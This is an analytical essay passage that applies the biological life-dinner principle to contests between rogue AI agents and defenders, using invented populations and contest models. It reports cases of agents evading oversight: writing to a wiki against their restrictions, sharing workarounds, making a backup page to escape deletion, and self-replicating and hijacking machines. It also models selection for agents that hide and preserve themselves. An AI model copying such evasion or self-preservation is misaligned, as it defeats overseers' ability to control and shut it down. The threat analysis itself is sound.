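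One way to infer such rates is to compare close relatives. If two related species of mouse have the same enemies but eat different foods, their vulnerability has changed less than their diet since their common ancestor. *Components of phylogenetic signal in trophic and mutualistic networks*, a 2012 conference abstract, reports this pattern in food webs, where a species' position on the family tree was more closely associated with its role as prey than with its role as a predator.

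This is evidence against a general rule that prey evolve faster, but a food web is a coarse record of an arms race. Rabbits could become much harder to catch and still appear in the web as food for foxes. A species may also change its diet because a new food has become available, without overcoming any defences.

### Prey that can kill

A fox that fails to catch a rabbit can try again, but a snake that swallows a newt too poisonous for it may die. Brodie and Brodie argued in 1999 that dangerous prey therefore reduce the imbalance between the two sides, or even reverse it. In the lifespan model, poisoning would add to the predator's selective deaths.

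The common garter snake of western North America eats newts of the genus *Taricha*. The newts' skin contains tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops nerves and muscles from working by blocking the channels that let sodium into their cells. The most toxic newts carry up to 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people. Some garter snakes have altered sodium channels and can eat whole newts without lasting harm, but this resistance makes them move more slowly.

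Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared newts' toxin with snakes' resistance to it at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They measured the toxin in 383 newts and used earlier tests of 2,449 snakes, in which researchers had injected the toxin and recorded how much more slowly the snakes crawled. They then estimated what would happen if an average local snake ate a local newt. If the snake would keep more than 85% of its normal speed, they counted it as unaffected. Below 15%, the snake would be immobilised or dead, and the newt would escape.

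Where every possible meeting falls on the same side of this range, small differences in toxicity or resistance no longer affect who survives, so neither side is under selection from the other. Hanifin and colleagues found ten such mismatches, and the snakes were ahead in all of them. No site had newts that were too toxic for every local snake. They note that this appears to contradict the life-dinner principle and might be an example of the reversal that Brodie and Brodie had predicted for deadly prey.

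The ten cases are weaker evidence than they seem. At six of the sites, the newts had little or no toxin, and the snakes had only the slight resistance that garter snakes inherited from ancestors, most of which had never met toxic newts. An arms race may never have begun there. The other four sites had toxic newts and extremely resistant snakes, which suggests that the snakes won an arms race, at least for now. But these sites are in two neighbouring regions with related snake populations, so resistance may have overtaken toxicity only once or twice.

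Genetics may also explain the snakes' success better than the stakes do. At one of the four sites, extreme resistance comes from a change to a single amino acid in a protein. Such a mutation can spread quickly and put a population ahead of its opponents in one step. Researchers know little about how newts make their toxin or how easily they could make more. However, newts elsewhere are more toxic than those at the four sites, so the losing populations had probably not reached a physical limit on toxicity.

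Better support for the dangerous-prey effect is that predators have evolved resistance more than once. Brodie, Feldman and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary response of predators to dangerous prey*, found that a second, distantly related species of garter snake had evolved it independently. Resistance seems to slow that species similarly. Common garter snakes lack such resistance where newts are absent or not poisonous, as expected if the danger from newts selects for it.

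Deadly prey strengthen selection on predators, but this may make predators more cautious rather than more resistant. If individual predators recognise the danger and avoid the prey, as in the model of the fork in the path, their species is under little pressure to evolve resistance. If predators keep eating the prey, those with better resistance leave more young.

### Cuckoos and their hosts

Dawkins and Krebs used cuckoos and other birds that lay their eggs in other species' nests as an example of an asymmetric arms race. Queller and Strassmann describe the conflict as one over whose young the host will raise. Cuckoos evolve eggs that resemble the host's, and hosts evolve to reject eggs that look wrong.

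Between cuckoos and their hosts, the attacker has more at stake. A cuckoo that never deceives a host leaves no young, so every cuckoo alive descends from an unbroken line of successful deceivers. A host that raises a cuckoo may lose a whole brood, but it can often breed again, and many hosts never have a cuckoo's egg in their nests. The life-dinner principle and the rare-enemy principle therefore both favour the cuckoo.

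Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose that cuckoos lay in 5% of nests, hosts reject half of the cuckoo eggs, and a host that accepts one loses its brood. A cuckoo whose eggs deceive 51% of hosts instead of 50% leaves 2% more young. A host that rejects 51% of cuckoo eggs instead of 50% raises only about 0.05% more young, because it rarely finds a cuckoo egg in its nest. Selection on the cuckoo is therefore about forty times as strong as on the host. If cuckoos laid in a quarter of all nests, the ratio would fall to about seven.

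Hosts gain even less from rejecting eggs if they mistakenly throw out some of their own. With cuckoos in 5% of nests, a host that detected every cuckoo egg but also threw out one in twenty of its own would do no better than one that accepted every egg. This may help explain why many hosts put up with cuckoos, and why some feed a chick much larger than themselves.

Hosts do respond when parasites become a regular problem. McLean and colleagues cite Robert and Sorci (1999), who reported that village weavers on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola rapidly increased their defences after parasitic birds had recently arrived in the area. They also cite Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), who described hosts that went beyond rejecting eggs and rejected the parasite's young.

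Biologists have applied the same reasoning to parasites that cause disease. Humphreys and Ruxton mention cases in which a parasite does very badly in a resistant host, while infection reduces the host's fitness only slightly and many hosts escape infection. The parasite is then under stronger selection to infect than the host is to resist. This does not hold for parasites in general, because some kill or sterilise their hosts.

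### Improvements that get no response

In 1986, the ecologist Peter Abrams challenged an assumption behind all these cases, that when one side improves, the other comes under pressure to respond. One of his reasons was that better-defended prey may become more numerous.

Suppose each fox needs five rabbits a month to survive and replace itself, and it finds ten and catches half. Rabbits then evolve to run faster, and foxes catch only a quarter of those they find, or 2.5 a month. Some foxes starve and others raise fewer cubs. With fewer foxes, rabbits become more common, until each remaining fox finds twenty a month and again catches five. A fox that is 1% better than its rivals at catching rabbits now gains about as much as it would have before the rabbits got faster.

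Selection on the foxes was stronger while they were hungry but returned to its old level once the numbers had adjusted. The rabbits have made a lasting improvement, and the foxes may have made only a small one. This example assumes that foxes have the time and energy to chase twice as many rabbits and that only foxes keep rabbit numbers down. If food for rabbits were scarce, their numbers might not double, and the stronger selection on foxes would last longer.

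The link can also break without a change in numbers. McLean and colleagues mention an objection by Greenwood, another critic of the principle, that some defences, such as gathering in groups, can raise the predator's success rate. Predators then have no new difficulty to overcome.

Abrams's argument also makes the evidence that seems to favour the life-dinner principle harder to interpret. Hanifin and colleagues note that theories of predator and prey populations in equilibrium also predict that arms races favour defence. If biologists found that prey had generally adapted more than their predators, changes in population size might be the cause, rather than the greater penalty prey face for losing a chase.

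### Where the principle still applies

The principle can still hold for particular pairs of species. Carlsson, Sarnelle and Strayer proposed in 2009 that how much of a predator's food the prey supplies matters, as well as the share of the prey's deaths that the predator causes. According to Humphreys and Ruxton's summary, the life-dinner principle should hold when one predator causes most of a species' deaths but eats mostly other things.

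Hunger can also change what a predator and its prey have at stake. Sih, another biologist whom Humphreys and Ruxton discuss, pointed out in 2005 that a starving predator may be hunting for its life, while prey about to starve gain little by escaping. He also noted that predators can survive a few missed meals but not a long stay in an area without prey. Selection may therefore act weakly on their ability to win any one chase but strongly on their ability to keep track of where prey gather.

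Most prey have several predators, which might make the life-dinner principle apply more strongly to some defences and less strongly to others. Speed helps an impala against both cheetahs and African wild dogs, so selection for speed depends on the total deaths from both. Selection for a defence that works against only one of them depends only on the deaths from that predator. Prey could therefore be well adapted to common methods of attack but helpless against a rare one, as with the fish that tentacled snakes eat.

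None of the field evidence separates the effect of stakes from the effect of numbers. McLean and colleagues recommend estimating how often prey are ahead because they run for their lives, and how often they are behind because they greatly outnumber their predators. One way would be to compare predator-prey pairs that have similar ratios of prey to predators but whose predators differ in how many failed hunts they can survive.

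## Which side has more at stake when defenders face rogue AI?

A fox is a predator to rabbits and prey to wolves. Rogue agents would also play both roles. In a takedown contest, defenders try to find and delete an agent, so the agent is the prey. In a resource contest, the agent tries to get money, accounts or computing power from a victim, so it is a predator, or a parasite if it keeps drawing on the same victim. The comparison between rogue agents and rabbits applies only to the takedown contest.

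Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, described a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Mining on hijacked machines makes money for someone else while the owners pay for the electricity and computing. An agent that nobody controlled could pay for its own servers this way. It might also support itself through honest freelance work. Its customers would then benefit and there would be no contest over resources, although defenders might still want to delete it.

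| Contest | Side | Role | Cost of failing once | Cost of failing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown | Rogue agent | Prey | The copy, and any copies it would have made | The whole lineage, once no copy is left |
| Takedown | Defender | Predator | Usually little, as the agent just keeps running | A growing rogue population, and possibly a catastrophe |
| Resource | Rogue agent | Predator or parasite | One wasted attempt | The copy, when it can no longer pay for its server |
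| Resource | Victim | Prey or host | Money, an account or some computing power | Ruin for a few, higher costs for most |

If only single encounters mattered, the life-dinner principle would predict that rogue agents get better at hiding faster than defenders get better at finding them. It would also predict that victims get better at guarding their property faster than agents get better at stealing it, because a failed theft may cost an agent only a few cents of computing.

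### Why the rogue side may have more to lose

An agent that runs on somebody else's computer is more like a parasite than a rabbit. Flegr (2009), in *Application of the “life-dinner” principle largely predetermines the outcome*, extends the principle to parasites. A parasite that loses to its host generally dies, while a host that loses generally only loses some fitness. Some parasites kill or sterilise their hosts, but Flegr thinks this makes little difference. Parasites usually do better if the host survives, so selection tends to make them milder until they reach some optimal level of harm.

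Rogue agents might become milder for a similar reason. Suppose one agent uses all of a hijacked server's computing power and the owner finds it after a day, while another uses 5% and runs unnoticed for a year. The first gets one server-day and the second gets about 18. The second server's owner loses more in total, but so little each day that an investigation may not seem worthwhile. Selection among agents would then keep defenders' losses small, so defenders would be under little pressure to improve. This applies only to agents that depend on continued access to a victim. An agent that steals a card number, spends what it can and moves on gains nothing from restraint.

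The defenders best placed to delete an agent may lose nothing by missing it. In Ortutay (2026), *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes an agent that has moved to rented hardware. Either the agent pays for the service itself, or the people who pay don't know it is there. If the agent pays, the hosting company would lose revenue by deleting it. The agent's victims have a reason to want it gone, but they may neither know where it runs nor be able to switch it off.

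A 2026 dispute over an old German-language wiki shows how unequal the stakes can be. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were working on a web-search task and were not supposed to write anything to the internet. They found a way to post on the wiki, which had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The investigators found about 18,000 posts by such agents, mostly on the wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. When the administrator started deleting the pages in alphabetical order, one agent noticed and made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

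The administrator stood to lose some time and the tidiness of a little-used site, while the agents stood to lose answers they relied on for their task. The deletions did not stop them. Their activity ended abruptly on 22 June, the day after the first visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the investigators think the company probably intervened. So someone could still control these agents, and the administrator was deleting pages rather than agents. The backup page would contribute to an arms race only if later agents inherited the trick or learned it from one another.

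### Copies and lineages

If the survival of the lineage matters more than that of any one copy, the rogue side may have very little at stake in any one encounter. Deleting one copy from a lineage of a thousand removes only 0.1% of it, and the remaining copies can soon replace the loss. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) argues that there is no single off switch once an agent has left its original infrastructure and begun to replicate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a self-sustaining population of agents that outlives the task it was deployed for, and no single party has the authority to shut it down everywhere.

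Selection on rabbits can be strong even when a fox catches only one in a thousand and hardly affects their population, because the rabbits that foxes catch differ genetically from those that escape. The size of a rogue agent's lineage likewise matters less than whether its copies differ in ways that their descendants inherit. If copies edit their own files and some edits make them harder to find, each round of deletions leaves a larger share of well-hidden copies. In that case, it makes sense to count copies, however many there are.

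If all thousand copies are identical, it doesn't matter which ones defenders delete, because the survivors are no better at hiding than the deleted copies were. Selection can then act only between lineages, and a lineage is at risk only when defenders might delete all of it. If a search has a 90% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, it has a 35% chance of finding every copy in a lineage of ten, but only about a 1 in 38,000 chance in a lineage of a hundred.

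Identical copies would probably not escape independently, though. A method that recognises one will tend to recognise them all, and a company that serves the underlying model could block every agent whose files contain the same text. A lineage of identical copies therefore loses little when one copy is deleted, but it may lose all of them at once. A varied lineage is harder to wipe out, and selection can act on its variation.

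An agent that plans might not treat its own deletion as a great loss if it cares only about finishing a task and other copies can finish it. Copies that don't protect themselves would tend to become rarer than copies that hide, unless their sacrifice helped others with the same files. A worker bee that dies defending the hive protects relatives that carry many of the same genes. Similarly, a rogue copy could help its lineage by drawing defenders away from 999 others.

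### What defenders can lose

Defenders' losses vary far more than the word "dinner" suggests. Individual attacks range from mildly embarrassing to life-threatening. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year but considers it largely manageable.

Rogue AI might do much worse. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* that Amodei was thinking of a more capable version of the group of agents that had attacked Hugging Face. According to Ortutay, he thought that a takeover of the Internet could be only six to twelve months away and that a network of hijacked machines could do billions of dollars of damage. A takeover could mean attacks on power grids, water systems and banks. In 2024,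 a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, without any attacker.

Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported that other experts doubted this was feasible. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that a takeover was unlikely anytime soon because the strongest models need huge data centres, and few places could host them. His objection applies less to agents that copy only their text files and rent the model, and it would weaken further if small models became able to replicate.

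If Amodei is right, defenders may be running for their lives too. But a large possible loss does not necessarily put them under strong selection. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 incidents cost the victim $1,000 and the remaining one costs $10 million. The average loss is about $11,000, and 91% of it comes from the one large incident. A tool that was useless against that incident could stay on the market for years, because almost none of its users would have an incident that exposed the failure.

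A catastrophe that struck everyone would cause even less selection among defenders. When the power grid fails, a hospital with excellent computer security loses electricity along with all the others, so careful defenders gain no advantage over careless ones. Selection can't act on a disaster that has never happened, but people can prepare for one, so the worst outcomes may affect defenders mainly through their plans and budgets.

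Having more at stake also does not make a defender respond faster. Ortutay notes that a company like Google could strengthen its defences, while schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software. A failure at a hospital or water plant could kill people, yet these may be among the last places to adapt.

### Takedowns and unpaid bills

The share-of-deaths rule lets us compare the two sides without assigning a value to a life or a dinner. Under this rule, the strength of selection on each side is proportional to the share of that side's losses that the contest causes. The figures in the following example are invented, because nobody has observed such a population.

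Suppose that a population of 1,000 rogue copies loses and replaces 250 a week, 200 because of unpaid bills and crashes and 50 because of takedowns. Takedowns then cause 20% of the losses. Defenders do not die, but they do replace their tools. Suppose that 2% of those replacements happen because a tool failed against rogue AI, and the rest because of the tool's price, age or failure against something else. Selection in the takedown contest is then ten times as strong on the rogue copies as on the tools.

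The number of copies doesn't affect this result. If the population had 100,000 copies and lost 20,000 a week to bills and crashes and 5,000 to takedowns, takedowns would still account for 20% of losses. Turnover does matter, because copies may be replaced much more often than tools. With 250 losses a week among 1,000 copies, the average copy lasts four weeks. If the average tool stays in use for four years, copies go through 52 generations for each generation of tools. But a company that sells security software can fix a weakness for all its customers after a single failure, so counting replacements understates how quickly tools can improve.

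Some takedowns may also contribute less to selection than others. If 30 of the 50 deleted copies were about to lose their servers anyway for lack of money, only the other 20, or 8% of all losses, would count as selective deaths, and selection would be four times as strong on the agents instead of ten times.

Deaths from unpaid bills are non-selective only with respect to hiding. They are selective in the resource contest, because an agent that was better at getting money would have paid. If 150 of the 200 losses come from unpaid bills and 50 from crashes, the resource contest causes 60% of all losses, and selection on the ability to get money is three times as strong as selection on the ability to hide. The agent loses almost nothing from each failed theft, but if it fails too often it loses its server, just as a fox that keeps missing rabbits starves.

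The victims lose more than the agents in any single theft, but selection may still be much weaker on the victims' precautions than on the agents. If rogue agents caused one in a thousand of the losses that lead people to replace their precautions, selection in the resource contest would be 600 times as strong on the agents as on the precautions.

Earning money may conflict with hiding, since every approach to a victim might alert somebody. Suppose a bolder variant approaches twice as many victims as the average copy, which halves its risk of an unpaid bill and doubles its risk of a takedown. Each week, a thousand copies of this variant would lose 75 to unpaid bills, 100 to takedowns and 50 to crashes, or 225 in all. They would last 11% longer on average than ordinary copies, so the variant would spread even though defenders deleted it twice as often.

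Heavier takedowns would favour caution. If defenders deleted 600 ordinary copies a week instead of 50, total losses would be 800. A variant that approached half as many victims would lose 650 (300 to takedowns, 300 to unpaid bills and 50 to crashes). Under these assumptions, selection favours bolder agents when unpaid bills cause more losses than takedowns, and quieter agents when takedowns cause more. Weak defences might therefore produce rogue agents that are easy to notice, while strong ones would favour agents that take little and stay hidden.

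A population can also make up for takedowns by copying itself faster. If takedowns in the original example doubled from 50 to 100 a week, the population could stay the same size by making 300 new copies a week instead of 250. Where copying takes few resources, this may be easier than learning to hide.

### Rogue agents as a rare enemy

The 2% in the example is low because it assumes that defenders mostly deal with other threats. A security tool that stops ordinary criminals will sell even if it misses every rogue agent. As long as rogue agents are a small share of the threats defenders face, they are a rare enemy, as the tentacled snake is for fish. Rogue agents, however, run into defenders often, because nearly every server, account or payment service they might use has some protection against abuse.

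When rabbits outnumber foxes, the life-dinner principle favours the rabbits, but the rare-enemy principle favours the foxes. In the takedown contest, both principles favour the rogue agents while they are rare, just as both favour cuckoos over their hosts. McLean and colleagues expect relative numbers to matter in parasitism too, wherever they affect how strongly one side selects on the other.

Defences that people built for other purposes can still stop rogue agents, even if such agents are rare. A bank that blocks suspicious payments will block some from people and some from programs, much as an impala's speed helps it against several predators. Rarity hinders the defences that work only against rogue agents, such as a method for tracing all the copies in a lineage. Rogue agents could do well where ordinary defences have a gap that few human criminals exploit.

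A threat that is rare on average can be common for one victim. About 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to the timeline on collusion.wiki. At that time, most other firms had never knowingly been attacked by one.

If rogue agents became more common, selection on defenders would increase. If they became ten times as common and everything else stayed the same, defenders would replace 20 tools because of rogue AI, instead of 2, for every 98 they replace for other reasons. Rogue AI would then account for 17% of tool replacements. Takedowns cause 20% of agent losses, so selection on tools would be nearly as strong as selection on agents.

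Competition among the agents could reverse the imbalance, because each might find it harder to earn with more agents looking for victims. If losses to unpaid bills rose from 150 to 350 per thousand copies while takedowns stayed at 50, takedowns would cause only 11% of losses. The agents would be under more pressure to earn and relatively less pressure to hide, so selection in the takedown contest would be stronger on the tools than on the agents.

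Defenders might respond too late. A population that doubles every week grows tenfold in just over three weeks, while a small organisation may need years to improve its defences. Rogue agents lose the advantage of being rare once they become common, but by then there could be far more of them to delete.

### How often defences catch online offenders

Nobody has measured how often defenders meet rogue agents, partly because defenders may not notice. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, found evidence that AI agents had used a web security service to get around limits on their internet access. They counted about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, and three attempts to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. The activity had begun by 6 March 2026, more than six months before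 they published. In December, Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argued that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept up with what AI systems can do. Defenders have no reason to replace a tool if they don't notice it has failed, so selection on defenders depends on the encounters they know about.

Figures for ordinary online crime give a rough idea of what else defenders face. ONS, the UK's statistics office, estimated that people in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million frauds and 817,000 cases of computer misuse in the year to June 2026. That is about one fraud for every eleven people aged 16 or over. If rogue agents had caused 1,000 of these incidents (again an invented figure), that would be about one in 5,300.

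Police have little time for each case. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports an analysis that found an average of 448 fraud and computer misuse offences for each full-time member of police cyber and economic crime teams. Over five years, these offences had risen by 88%, while staffing had risen by 31%.

Even for other types of crime, most offences do not lead to a charge. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* gives a rate of 7.3% for offences against individual victims, excluding fraud and computer misuse. But an offender who keeps offending takes the risk of being caught each time. If that risk were only 1% per offence, the police would have a 95% chance of catching somebody who committed 300 offences, even if each victim met the offender only once. A rogue agent that tried to rob many victims would be in a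 similar position to that offender.

Companies that run online services act against abusers much more often than the police do. Anthropic reports banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), the latter about 63,000 a day. The bans cover many kinds of breach, including use from unsupported regions, so they are not a count of rogue agents. But they suggest that an agent renting its model from a large company would face a defender with plenty of practice.

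Some of the bans were mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans. When an enemy is rare, such mistakes can outweigh the benefit of looking for it, as they can for birds that throw out their own eggs. If one account in 100,000 belonged to a rogue agent, a check that wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest accounts would ban about 100 honest customers for every agent it could catch. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a rogue agent, the check would ban about one honest customer for every agent it could catch, and a company could justify it much more easily.

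Fake accounts on Facebook show that a population can survive a very high rate of takedowns. Meta (2026) acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion, or about 12 million a day, in the fourth. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, these totals exclude the millions of attempts to create fake accounts that it blocks each day, and it often detects new fakes within minutes. Yet Meta estimated that fakes made up about 4% of daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth.

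Takedowns probably cause a far larger share of losses among these accounts than the 20% in the invented example, so selection for avoiding detection should be strong. But much of the variation is in the methods of the people who create the accounts. Those people survive when Meta deletes an account and can use what they learned to make the next one. A rogue lineage would have a similar advantage if its surviving copies could find out why the others had disappeared.

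## Do planners respond to stakes as evolving populations do?

What a rabbit learns about foxes doesn't change the genes it passes on. But a rogue copy that worked out why other copies had disappeared could change its own files the same day. Defenders also improve mainly by learning and spending.

The strength of selection depends on the share of deaths a contest causes, and only indirectly on how bad each loss is. A planner can respond directly to the size of a loss, even before it happens. Stakes might therefore matter more between planners than between foxes and rabbits, although a side's costs and how its losses are divided also affect how hard it tries.

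### Planning and selection in the same lineage

A lineage of agents that copy their own text files could improve through two kinds of optimisation. Each agent pursues a goal and looks for ways around obstacles, such as a blocked account. Any changes an agent makes to its files are also passed on to its copies, so the changes made by the agents that spread most become more common.

Planning can be much faster than selection. Suppose one copy in a thousand has an edit that gives it 10% more descendants per generation than the other copies. Selection alone would take about 72 generations to spread the edit to half the population, or five and a half years if a generation lasts four weeks. An agent that understood why the edit worked could send it to every copy it knew of in an afternoon. But an agent may be wrong about why defenders deleted other copies, and selection will spread a helpful edit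 even if no agent notices or understands it.

Planning also gives selection more inherited differences to act on, because copies inherit what their parent wrote down. If an agent records that a certain hosting company checks new customers' payment cards, its later copies start with that information. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives this inheritance of acquired traits as one reason AI could evolve faster than organisms. Agents might even plan to differ from one another. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) suggests that an agent creating others might avoid exact clones, since an opponent could find a weakness they all share.

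Selection can in turn change what agents plan for. Copies that don't protect themselves tend to become rarer, so after many generations most of the remaining agents might be planning for survival, whatever their original owners asked them to do.

### Is AI already under natural selection?

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection will shape AI populations even if no agent goes rogue. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet these conditions without reproducing like animals, because developers build new systems from old designs and data, and companies imitate their competitors' most successful products.

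Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, meaning they behave in ways that spread them at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, a company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options and will generally do better, so agents like it will spread. People make these choices, but competition limits what they can choose. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial selection, in which people choose what to breed, from natural selection.

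In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich think this distinction is essential for predicting what AIs will be like. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, as wolves do. But people often kill dogs that attack them, or stop them from breeding, so selection has made many breeds meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction. If it escapes that control, it becomes *feral*, and *blind selection*, in which nobody chooses what survives, can take over. AI has so far been domesticated by this standard, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

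A domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some breeders have wanted aggressive dogs, and an army might select AIs for how well they kill. But competition doesn't always favour dangerous products. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate, since a general-purpose AI could cause harm in many unforeseen ways, whereas engineers understand the main ways a nuclear reactor can fail.

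The two sides disagree much less about rogue agents. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs could be a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power. Such AIs would be feral, but Boudry and Friederich do not think they would necessarily be under blind selection. An AI intelligent enough to decide what its successors should be like would direct their evolution, much as a breeder does. The life-dinner principle would then be a poor guide to how fast such AIs improved, because the principle concerns selection.

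Agents that redesign themselves would probably still be under some selection. If each copy changed its files based on its own guess about what defenders look for, defenders would delete more of the copies that had guessed wrong. Selection would matter much less if all the copies followed one plan or shared every lesson immediately.

### The dispute over feral agents

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. But they argued that domestication is less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich suggest. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose weights are public, so many people with different aims take part in the selection. Animal breeders also selected mainly for traits that did not affect their control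 over the animals, such as fur colour, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which may make AIs harder to control.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many people is still not blind. Thousands of breeders with different preferences produced the many kinds of dog, and a similar variety of preferences makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. If criminals select agents that can get past filters, the harm comes from what the criminals want. He adds that chess programs far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The comparison has limited use for agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can set up servers for its owner can also set them up for itself.

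Boudry nevertheless expects some AIs to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He also accepts his opponents' warning that imperfect attempts to delete such AIs would select for the ones best at evading deletion, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research goes further, stating that imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that enable escape. That need not be true of takedowns. In the earlier example of a thousand rogue copies, selection for getting money was three times as strong as selection for hiding.

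The exchange continued in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that people can judge complex AIs only by how they behave, so even careful breeders may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and called for regulation before the danger is obvious. Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without understanding their animals' genes. He rejected a general rule of precaution because avoiding a technology can also do harm, but he supported a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

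Regulators would also need a way to tell when breeding has given way to an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose measurable thresholds for this, with an assessment that covers the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. Until someone makes such measurements, it is hard to know how much a rogue lineage would depend on selection and how much on planning.

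### A contest between two planners

Economists often use a *Tullock contest* to study planners who compete for a prize. Each side chooses how much effort to put in, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If a rogue agent puts three units of effort into hiding and a defender puts one into finding it, the agent stays hidden 75% of the time. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a version in which the players can differ in how much they value the prize and in how much each unit of effort reduces their payoff.

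Let A be the agent and D the defender. Their stakes are VA and VD, their costs per unit of effort are cA and cD, and their efforts are xA and xD. The agent's expected gain, after subtracting the cost of its effort, is

VA · xA/(xA + xD) − cA · xA

The agent should add effort until one more unit would cost as much as it is worth. Differentiating with respect to xA and setting the result to zero gives the first line below, and the same steps for the defender give the second:

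VA · xD/(xA + xD)² = cA

VD · xA/(xA + xD)² = cD

Dividing the second line by the first and rearranging gives

xA/xD = (VA/cA) / (VD/cD)

The agent's share of the total effort, and therefore its chance of winning, is

PA = (VA/cA) / (VA/cA + VD/cD)

At these levels of effort, neither side could do better by changing its own effort alone, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*.

If effort costs both sides the same and the agent has ten times as much at stake, the agent makes ten times as much effort and wins 10/11 of the time, or 91%. As in the life-dinner principle, the side with more at stake has the advantage, but a planner gains it by trying harder rather than by evolving. If effort costs the defender a twentieth as much, the defender's ratio of stake to cost, VD/cD, rises from 1 to 20 and the agent's chance of winning falls to 10/30, or 33%. The defender then makes twice as much effort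 as the agent while spending a tenth as much.

Dari-Mattiacci (2013) distinguishes contestants' motivation (how much they value the prize) from their strength (how much additional effort achieves). A rabbit "running for his life" has more motivation than the fox, but not necessarily more strength. Defenders might have more strength if a company could write one detection rule and apply it to millions of accounts. They would have less if each new rule also blocked many honest customers.

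The percentages depend on how costs rise with effort. In *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025), the odds of winning follow the square root of the ratio between the two sides' stakes per unit of cost when each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. The agent with ten times as much at stake would then win 76% of the time instead of 91%. Against the defender with the lower costs, it would win 41% of the time instead of 33%.

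In a Tullock contest, a side that makes no effort always loses to one that makes any. But Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that Tullock's formula represents one of two main families of contest model. In the other, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts rather than their ratio, so a side that makes no effort may still win. This may be more realistic for defenders, since a bank that does nothing specifically about rogue agents will still block some of their payments.

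Changing one side's stake also changes the other side's effort. Nti's *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* found that when the favourite's stake rises, the underdog makes less effort, but when the underdog's stake rises, both make more. Suppose again that the agent's stake is 10, the defender's is 1 and their costs are equal. If the agent's stake doubles, the defender cuts its effort by 45% and the agent's chance of winning rises to 95%. If the defender's stake doubles instead, the defender more than triples its effort, the agent increases its own by two thirds, and the agent's chance of winning falls to 83%.

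A defender that is far behind may therefore decide that catching up isn't worth the effort. Similarly, in the model of running speeds, a small increase in speed made less difference when one species was much faster than the other.

The contest model assumes that each side knows the other's stakes and cost of effort, which is unlikely here. It also assumes that the agent values its own survival. An agent that doesn't mind being deleted has a VA close to zero and will hardly resist. Selection could raise VA over many generations.

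### Why defenders may spend too little

Even a defender that calculates perfectly should accept some losses. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025), which describes attackers and defenders as learning agents that adapt to each other, calls absolute security "neither achievable nor economically sustainable". In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much an organisation should spend on protecting information. For two broad ways in which spending might lower the chance of a breach, both with diminishing returns, they found that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the organisation would expect without the spending.

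The limit is easiest to derive when each extra dollar removes the same proportion, *k*, of the risk that remains. If the expected loss without any spending is *L* and the organisation spends *z*, its total cost is

L · exp(−kz) + z

The total is lowest when the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar, which happens at

z = ln(kL)/k

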